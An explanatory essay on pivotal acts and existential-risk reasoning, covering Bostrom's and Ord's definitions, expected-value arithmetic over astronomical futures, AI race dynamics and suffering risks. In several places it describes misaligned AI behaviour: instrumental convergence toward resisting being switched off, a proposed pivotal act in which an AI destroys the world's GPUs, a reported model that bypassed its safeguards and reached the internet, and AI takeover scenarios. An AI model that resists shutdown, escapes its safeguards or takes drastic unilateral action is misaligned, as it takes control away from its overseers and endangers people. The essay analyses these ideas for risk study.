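# Pivotal acts, pivotal events and the vocabulary of astronomical stakes

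## The problem that pivotal acts are meant to solve

A pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference to the world a billion years later. The standard example is an AI that destroys every graphics processor on Earth, the chips used to train and run AI, so that nobody can build an AI that kills everyone. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Yudkowsky does not advocate destroying the processors. He uses the example to show roughly how much power an AI would need to carry out a pivotal act, and he calls it a mild overestimate.

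The example will look mad to anyone who does not already believe that AI could kill everyone, and that a developer could not prevent this simply by building its own AI with care. The billion years come from a line of thought about the value of the future that predates the idea of a pivotal act and is not itself about AI.

### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Researchers set different thresholds for it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, at 10% each, and a system is an AGI when it reaches 100%. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher threshold, requiring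 a system to perform at least as well as the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a more distant AI that might be to people what people are to frogs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, criticizes all such definitions. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it proves little about generality, and it prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

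The dispute matters less here than one might expect, because the argument for pivotal acts depends on whether a system is capable enough to destroy the world or to stop somebody else from destroying it. For example, a machine that could not hear would lose a tenth of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but it might still be able to design a pathogen.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or humanity intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces concern about alignment back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The paper also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Iason Gabriel between aligning a system with somebody's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can differ.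 For example, a system that follows an instruction to the letter may do something the person giving it never intended, and a system that satisfies a person's preferences may damage their interests.

A misaligned system is one that pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended. It need not malfunction in any ordinary sense. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law and AI, gives an example that works like a small proof. Suppose that the designers tell an AI to minimise human suffering, and write the goal as a sum over time:

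S = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the amount of suffering in the first year, s₂ the amount in the second, and so on. People suffer even in ideal conditions, so every term stays above zero for as long as anybody is alive. The AI therefore minimizes the total by killing everyone immediately, which makes all the later terms zero. This is a correct solution to the wrong formula, and a more capable system would only have found it sooner.

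In the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that understanding what people want would not make a highly intelligent machine care about it. He relies on two theses. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, so a clever system is not automatically kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources, self-improvement and freedom from interference. He illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to kill people even though it does not hate them, because they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips and they might switch it off.

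Orthogonality is a thesis about what is possible, so it does not establish how likely a real system is to turn out badly. The argument that a bad outcome is likely depends on a further claim, that present techniques cannot reliably give a system smarter than its makers the right goal. This is the most disputed part of the argument, partly because people set different standards of success. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but systems could fall short of that guarantee and still behave well nearly all the time. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed some enormous feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to meet even this much lower standard.

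### Several developers

Even if Yudkowsky is too pessimistic and one careful group builds an AGI that behaves as intended, the world is still in danger. Other groups also have computers and researchers, and one of them could build an unsafe AGI a year later. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a plain restatement of Yudkowsky's essay, adds that the first AGI may help people build more, with no guarantee that those will also behave well.

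Yudkowsky argues that the problem has a deadline, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay the deadline, because building an AGI would take a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power and smaller developers would catch up. Removing the deadline would require a complete stop to progress in both hardware and software, over the whole Earth. Building a system too weak to do harm would not help either. Such a system, which he compares to a sponge, would be perfectly safe but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

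If ten developers each build an AGI, and each has an independent 10% chance of building one that destroys the world, the world has about a 35% chance of surviving (0.9^10). These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the total risk grows with the number of developers.

| What the developers do | Chance that the world survives |
|---|---|
| All ten build, each with a 10% risk | 35% |
| One of the ten removes its own risk entirely; the other nine carry on | 39% |
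| All ten cut their risk to 1% | 90% |
| The first builds with a 10% risk and then prevents the other nine from building | 90% |

Making a single developer perfectly safe improves the odds by about four percentage points. The last row shows a pivotal act, in which the leading developer uses its AGI, while few or no other groups have one, to change the situation so that the others cannot destroy the world. The row above shows an equally good result without any developer having to stop the others, provided that good practice spreads to all ten.

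In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, hopes for roughly this outcome through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety techniques, others adopt them, and firms that lag behind lose recruits. His evidence comes mostly from hiring. He reports that when candidates told other companies they had chosen Anthropic instead because of a responsible practice, those companies soon took more interest in it. If one accepts this account from an interested party, the effect is real, but it falls far short of showing that every developer's risk will fall tenfold. He grants that commercial competition also works against safety. Rendall and colleagues fear the same of competition between states, where a race to reach AGI first could erode both safety practice and the rules that govern it.

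Amodei also questions the table's assumption that one unsafe AGI is enough to end the world even when safe ones are around. He expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, a late and reckless developer becomes less dangerous as safe systems become more common, and multiplying the ten chances together exaggerates the problem. The calculation still holds if attack is much easier than defence, as Yudkowsky believes it will be at that level of capability.

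ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not closely follow what the Americans do. This is one commentator's estimate, and it concerns the models of 2026, which may be a poor guide to the race for AGI. Still, if the gap stayed as it is, a careful American group that reached AGI first would have about half a year before the nearest Chinese rival did, not counting its American competitors.

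### Why the yardstick is a billion years

Someone who cares only about people now alive has enough reason to want the world not to end, so the argument so far does not need to consider the next billions of years. Measuring the stakes over that timescale comes from the study of existential catastrophes, which are events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of its long-term potential, and it relies on expected value.

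The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a charity can pay for either a programme that is certain to save 100 lives or a research project that has a one in a thousand chance of saving a million lives and otherwise saves nobody. The programme has an expected value of 100 lives, and the research has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives. Somebody who goes by expected value pays for the research, knowing that it will almost certainly save nobody. Many sensible people are uneasy about this choice, and they remain uneasy when the numbers get larger.

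Let N be the number of people who will live in the future if humanity survives, and let p be the probability that it does. If extinction means no future people at all, the expected number of future lives is p × N. An action that raises p by a small amount d adds d × N. Take d to be one in a million, a change far too small for anyone to notice:

- If N is 10 billion, the action is worth 10,000 lives in expectation.
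- If N is 10 trillion, it is worth 10 million.
- If N is 10,000 trillion, it is worth 10 billion, which is more than everyone now alive.

The change in probability is the same each time, so the expected values differ only because the size of the future does. A change of d in that probability, with N future people at stake, saves more lives in expectation than an action certain to save B lives today when d × N is greater than B. The two are equal at N = B/d, which is a trillion people for a million lives and a one-in-a-million change. The possible number of future people depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads, and some estimates go far beyond a trillion.

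The hard part of the calculation is estimating d. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in humanity's chance of survival, so in practice the figure is a guess. A large N magnifies mistakes as much as benefits. If an action that seemed slightly helpful is in fact slightly harmful, the same formula gives an immense loss.

The arithmetic also makes almost anything look important. A modest paper with some remote bearing on AI safety can claim a d of one in a billion, and its author can multiply that by as large an N as they like. The arithmetic explains why effects on the very long run might outweigh everything else, while the word "pivotal" applies only to the few acts whose effect on the long run is large. An act counts as pivotal by the difference it makes over billions of years, and most events, however terrible, make no visible difference over such a span. A financial crash can ruin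 millions of lives and leave no trace after a thousand years. Extinction would still make a difference after a billion years, and so would an act that ended the danger of extinction. An action that raised the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% would not count as pivotal, although by the formula it would be worth a hundredth of the entire future.

Delaying the danger is also not enough. The short forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. When a delay ends, the several developers are still there, and they face the same problem unless something else has changed. A delay may still be well worth having, since somebody may use the time to solve alignment.

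In late 2026, the leading developers responded to safety concerns by delaying training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. The article also reported that both companies admitted that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer.

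## 2002 to 2014: existential risk and the arithmetic of an astronomical future

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the danger a delay would remove against what would be lost by waiting. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He had defined existential risk a year earlier, and most later definitions are variations on his.

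### The 2002 definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and their intensity, meaning how badly they would affect each of those people. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways of coping with it. A terminal one kills them or cripples their prospects irreversibly. His grid has six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
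|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a conventional world war, and even a decade of Nazi-style rule, as endurable risks because he thought humanity could eventually recover from them, though both would be horrible.

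The words about potential admit disasters that leave people alive. Bostrom named four classes of disaster, borrowing partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. One of his examples is a superintelligence that, when somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.
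- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", his word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives. A world government that stopped technological progress for good would cause one.
- In a shriek, a posthuman society does arise, but it realizes only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. For example, one person's mind, copied onto a computer, might make itself far cleverer than everybody else and arrange the world to suit itself.
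- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value. Beings that put all their resources into growth might outcompete beings that keep some back for play.

Bostrom openly accepted that a failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster, of the kind he called a crunch, because humanity would never become posthuman. Somebody content with ordinary human life may wonder why that is a disaster at all. His view matters for any plan to save the world by stopping a technology, because a stop that is permanent and broad enough would also count as an existential disaster.

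Nick Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he offered this as a subjective opinion, not a calculation. He also counted as existential risks some dangers that later proved impossible. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but anyone deciding at the time had to rely on what they knew then.

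The 2002 paper also describes something close to a pivotal act, nearly two decades before the term's current usage. In Bostrom's scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct almost anything atom by atom. Designs for a tiny self-copying robot that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, a defence against it is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own. Bostrom thought the only option was to stop assemblers from spreading until somebody had deployed a reliable defence. He would begin with regulation and persuasion, but if some states still refused to join, a powerful nation or coalition would have to use force against them before they had attacked anyone.

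With AGI in place of the assembler, this is the predicament of the ten developers, where one group is ahead, the others are catching up, and a single failure anywhere is enough to cause disaster. Bostrom gave the task of intervening to governments, whereas Yudkowsky imagines a developer using its own AI. Bostrom also wanted the intervention to go no further than necessary, and suggested compensating the people of the offending country. His example depends on the stipulation that everyone can tell in advance that attack will beat defence. A government that was wrong about this would have started an unnecessary war.

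### Lives lost per second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the stars. Stars are already giving off energy that goes unused, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it contains roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.

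His cautious estimate assumes that 10^10 (ten billion) biological humans live around an average star. His larger estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. A computer using the whole energy output of a star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and he took a human brain to perform about 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds.

| | Biological people | Simulated people |
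|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star at any one time | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| People alive at any one time | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | over 10^13 | about 10^29 |

The last row comes from dividing the population by the length of a life in seconds. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so a population of 10^23 people who each live for a century amounts to about 3 × 10^13 lives per second. The same division gives about 3 × 10^28 for simulated people, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29. Each second of delay loses that second's worth of lives because the stars keep burning in the meantime, and starting later does not make them last longer.

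In an earlier paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković had estimated the loss at 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom set that figure aside because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing. The larger of his own two estimates also depends on an unproven idea, that a simulated brain would have experiences. If it would not, the loss in the right-hand column of the table falls to zero, but the loss in the left-hand column is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

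The argument depends more on its moral assumptions than on its astronomy. Bostrom supposed that the future lives would be worth living, that two such lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. He pointed out that accepting something like this does not require utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by the total well-being they produce. A person who values friendship or artistic achievement can also add these up across people, and slightly discounting later lives would not change the result. But a person who thinks nothing is lost when a happy life fails to begin would not count the figures in the table as losses.

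Later writers have often used the paper's title for a different loss, the one humanity would suffer by dying out. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, suggests keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay and using "astronomical stakes" for what humanity would lose if it never expanded or expanded badly. The distinction is useful because the cost of delay is a reason to hurry, while the other loss is a reason to be careful.

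### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom considered and rejected the conclusion that hastening technology is the best thing anyone could do, even if each second of delay in settling space means ten trillion fewer lives. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody alive can change the date of settlement by more than a few years or decades.

Suppose that the resources last for T years and produce value at a steady rate, and that humanity survives to use them with probability p. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p × T. Now suppose that people wait D years and use the time to raise the probability of survival by one percentage point. The expected value becomes proportional to (p + 0.01) × (T − D), and the two are equal when

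D = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

With T at a billion years, D is about ten million years, or one per cent of T, if survival is already nearly certain. If the chance of survival is 50%, each percentage point is a larger share of that chance, so the break-even delay rises to almost twenty million years. At 10%, it is about ninety million. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is therefore the low end of the range, and it would be higher if the resources lasted longer.

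Settling space one second earlier would gain ten trillion lives, but reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth as much as settling it ten million years, or about 300 trillion seconds, earlier. Nick Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian the reduction of existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

This result makes the losses from drastic action look small. A thousand-year halt to AI would lose one millionth of the future, or 0.0001%. If AGI carried a 1% risk of extinction and a century of research could halve it, the gain would be 50,000 times the loss from waiting that century.

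The comparison between one percentage point of existential risk and ten million years of delay leaves out other risks during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else apart from AI add up to an existential risk of one in ten thousand per year, a century of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, so the longest justifiable delay falls from ten million years to a hundred. Bostrom had himself argued in 2002 that an early superintelligence would be desirable because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology. By this arithmetic, a long delay is worthwhile only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime. Halting AI while the other dangers remained would be much less beneficial than the astronomical figures suggest, unless AI was by far the greatest danger.

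### If only existing people count

In his 2003 argument, Bostrom added up all the lives that might ever be lived. He also considered the "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. On this view, if no one alive today will live to see the stars settled, the loss from extinction is the rest of the existing population's natural lives, which he put at an average of 40 years for each of six billion people. That is a terrible loss, but in his view it is comparable to the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would not take priority over everything else.

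He then argued that the chance of living to see the settlement is not negligible. Medicine might find a way to stop ageing within a few decades, and he thought it overconfident to put the probability below 1%. People now alive would then have a great deal to gain personally from a good future, but only if it came before they died. Anyone who cares about existing people must therefore weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. A total utilitarian facing the same conflict should always choose safety.

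Bostrom returned to this balance more than twenty years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter. He compares the launch with a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model people have an average of 40 years left, and a successful launch would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

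(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The size of this number depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching, so comparing the two is less useful than it looks. Bostrom's further models let people wait while researchers make the system safer. In these models, an average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so when the risk of a launch is small, reducing it by one percentage point is worth about five months of delay. His 2003 figure was ten million years, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of whose lives to count.

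As a rough example, suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%, while 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, so waiting is better. After three years, the gain from waiting another year is less than 2.5%, so launching is better, with a risk of about 10%.

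The death rate in this calculation is too high for short delays. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. His constant rate gets the average remaining lifetime right but places many deaths too early, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. With a death rate near the real one, the best delay in the same calculation is seven or eight years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 4%. Both delays are tiny next to ten million years, and the best delays in Bostrom's own tables are mostly under a decade, but the difference between the two would matter a great deal to the people living through the launch.

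His more detailed models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly, so the best course in his models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. People who discount future years of life, or who dislike gambling with the years they have, should generally wait longer. The old and the sick should prefer an earlier date than the young and healthy.

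Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the argument to readers of his newsletter in *Import AI 445* with the words "so we should go for it". Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, called it a case for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, writes that his results do not on their own imply any policy, and he lists many ways in which an attempted pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but that this part might never get written. The 2026 paper therefore does not change the 2003 ranking of safety over speed for anyone who counts future generations.

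### The 2013 revision and maxipok

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the 2002 scheme. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to ruin, drastically and permanently, its chances of developing in a desirable way. He also made the grid finer and renamed intensity "severity". Scope now runs from one person, through a locality, the whole globe and many generations, to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are crushing for nearly all future generations. Bostrom noted that one could extend the severity axis to fates much worse than death, which later writers would name separately, but he did not explore them.

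New classes of existential risk replaced the bangs and whimpers. They are defined in terms of "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly the highest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
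| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value and cannot be put right | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | Some whimpers |

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever form it takes, so it would not by itself be a catastrophe if our descendants were no longer *Homo sapiens*. A flawed realization could look like a success from outside. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy the wealth.

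To show why extinction differs from other disasters, Bostrom quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

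Bostrom estimated how much life the last 1% would preserve. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is 10^16 lives. If humans settle planets throughout the reachable universe, the total is at least 10^34 years of life. If minds can run on computers, it is at least 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. Even with the smallest estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) saves 100 million lives in expectation.

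His largest example contains an arithmetic error. He gave the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being right and considered reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20. He valued this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The correct product is 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times as many. The error doesn't change his argument.

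Bostrom's practical advice did not require such precision. His rule of thumb, maxipok, which he proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013, is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. No action can remove every chance of extinction, so the worst outcome is always that everybody dies, and maximin would imply that people should enjoy the time they have left.

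Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of survival with a mediocre future, and another gives an 89% chance with a future twice as good. The first policy is better under maxipok, although the second has nearly twice the expected value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* traces the rule to an assumption that nearly all futures are either very good or catastrophic. Bostrom offered maxipok only as an aid to setting priorities, and he allowed that there are moral aims other than preventing catastrophe.

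Bostrom was also more worried about the misuse of power in the 2013 paper than in the 2002 one. He warned that people could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services or restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy efforts of this sort could increase existential risk overall. His 2002 case for pre-emptive force included no such warning about the people who would use it.

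### The cosmic endowment

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called what is at stake the "cosmic endowment" and estimated its size. The endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. It is finite even if the universe is not, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing sent from Earth today, not even light, will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. According to a note in Bostrom's 2013 paper, that distance is 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, as measured today.

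No spacecraft can travel as fast as light, so the region a civilisation could settle is smaller than the region light could reach. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much smaller in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagined a civilisation that takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and uses the power to launch small probes at every galaxy within range. Each probe would slow down on arrival, make copies of itself from local material and spread through the galaxy. The title refers to their estimate that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

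A probe that coasts between galaxies faces two handicaps. It starts out slower than light, and the expansion of space gradually reduces its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. If one simplifies by assuming that the expansion is already purely exponential, a probe launched at speed v eventually covers this fraction of the distance that light would cover:

(γ − 1) / (γ × v/c), where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light.

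The number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the distance, so speed matters a great deal. The middle column below uses this simplified formula, and the right-hand column gives the results of Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation.

| Launch speed | Distance, as a share of light's | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 27% | about 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 50% | about 760 million |
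| 99% of light speed | 87% | about 4.1 billion |

In his book, Bostrom estimates that about 6 × 10^18 stars could be reached at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99% of it. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. At the higher speed, this gives about 10^35 human lives. His figure for simulated minds is 10^58.

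These totals are much larger than those he published a year earlier. The 2013 figure for biological humans, 10^34 years of life, amounts to 10^32 lives of 100 years each. Most of the thousandfold increase comes from changing one guess, the 2013 paper's supposition that one star in a thousand has a suitable planet. The physics of how far a probe can travel is far better established than any estimate of what it would find, or the assumption that people will one day build machines that can copy themselves in another galaxy after a journey of billions of years.

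Armstrong and Sandberg's picture can also be used to estimate how much would be lost by delay. As space expands, galaxies at the edge of the reachable region move out of range. On the simplified formula, the number within reach falls by about one part in five billion every year, so losing one per cent takes about fifty million years. The expansion of the universe therefore gives no more reason to hurry than the burning of the stars did.

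### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to humanity. Like Bostrom in 2013, he included any descendants humanity may have. He dropped technological maturity from the definition. He also dropped the separate mention of extinction, because extinction is the most complete way of losing those futures.

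Ord described two kinds of existential catastrophe other than extinction. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation falls everywhere and the survivors can never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues but becomes locked into a form with little value. A regime might impose such a world by force, or people might drift into it through competition although hardly anyone wanted it. They might also choose it, for instance by adopting a mistaken ideology and making it impossible to abandon.

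In each case, the loss must be permanent. A war that killed nine people in ten would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered. An AI takeover that killed nobody and kept everyone comfortable could be one if people could never again decide their own future. Ord did not fully settle how to measure the loss, which could be judged by the best future still possible or by how good a future humanity could expect if it acted as wisely as possible from then on. After a collapse with a one in a thousand chance of recovery, the best possible future would be as good as before, but the expected value of the future would have fallen almost to nothing.

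Under this definition, an attempt to prevent extinction can itself cause an existential catastrophe. If a government stopped dangerous AI from being built by setting up a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, humanity would avoid extinction but still suffer an existential catastrophe.

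## 2011 to 2017: names for outcomes worse than extinction

An empty universe and a universe full of people in agony are both existential catastrophes by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because in each case humanity loses nearly everything it could have achieved. Most people would think the agony far worse. Someone who regards extinction as the worst possible outcome will favour almost anything that makes it less likely, while someone who fears worse outcomes will first ask what kind of future the survivors would have.

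In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) used the term "hyper existential catastrophe" for some kind of hell, and said that a big risk of one could justify accepting slightly more existential risk overall. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a hell from 2% to 1% but raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 12%. The total chance of an existential catastrophe rises from 12% to 13%, so the policy fails maxipok. But someone who thinks the badness of the hell would outweigh the goodness of a good future should accept it.

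### Suffering in space

Bostrom estimated the cosmic endowment by counting the lives that a spacefaring civilisation could support. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), Brian Tomasik asked how many of those lives would be miserable. Great suffering could occur without anyone being cruel. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life many times over, in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. Useful computer programs might contain learning processes similar enough to pain in a brain that they suffer too.

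Tomasik estimated a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even if humans or their descendants stayed in control. The main counterargument is that settlers might rescue suffering animals on other planets. He replied that nobody has found any, and that life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilisation that used the rest could run far more minds than it could rescue. The 70% is a personal judgement about suffering alone and doesn't count happiness. A future with a trillion happy people for every miserable one could still contain more suffering than if space had never been settled.

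He did not want people who shared his concern to oppose space settlement. They would almost certainly lose, and he thought they would do better to offer to leave the settlers alone if the settlers took precautions against suffering.

### S-risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, argued for treating these dangers as a separate category, called suffering risks or s-risks. It credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would dwarf the total in Earth's history so far.

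The 2016 essay, in a version last edited in 2019, instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with all the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. If this expected amount is a million times the suffering in Earth's history, an event that would add a thousand times the historical amount easily meets the 2017 definition. But it adds only 0.1% to the expected amount, so it might not meet the 2019 one.

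Sotala and Gloor also separated three outcomes that the single word covers:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds everything in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber, at some point in time, those whose lives are mostly happy.
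- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live.

The probability of such outcomes is very uncertain. Althaus and Gloor argued that astronomical suffering could arise in many ways, so at least one may well occur even if each is improbable. With twenty independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 33%. However, nobody knows how many routes there are or whether they are independent. The same reasoning also applies to happiness that arises by accident. Althaus and Gloor acknowledged this, but replied that far fewer arrangements of matter would produce something people value highly than would produce something that suffers.

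*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, argues that even an AI aligned with present values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent.

### A goal with the wrong sign

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in December 2017, covers outcomes worse than extinction from the perspective of AI design. It defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AGI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

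Suppose that developers manage to write down a formula, V, that scores every possible future by what humanity truly values. They build an AI that brings about whichever future scores highest. Then a programming mistake, or a stray particle that changes one bit of memory, puts a minus sign in front of the formula. With invented scores, the AI faces these options:

| Future | Score under V | Score after the error |
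|---|---|---|
| Everybody flourishes | 100 | −100 |
| Nothing but paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Torture on the largest possible scale | −100 | 100 |

The AI now chooses torture. It is as capable as before, and because its developers succeeded in describing what people value, it also has an exact description of what they dread. A paperclip maximiser with the same fault would merely try to minimise the number of paperclips.

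On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls such a case a near miss, meaning one that falls just short of success, and stresses that the reversed sign is a toy example. Error-correcting memory would deal with stray particles, and separate teams could check one another's formulas. Still, people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked about a fraudulent email, replied that it was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account, so the mistake did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have.

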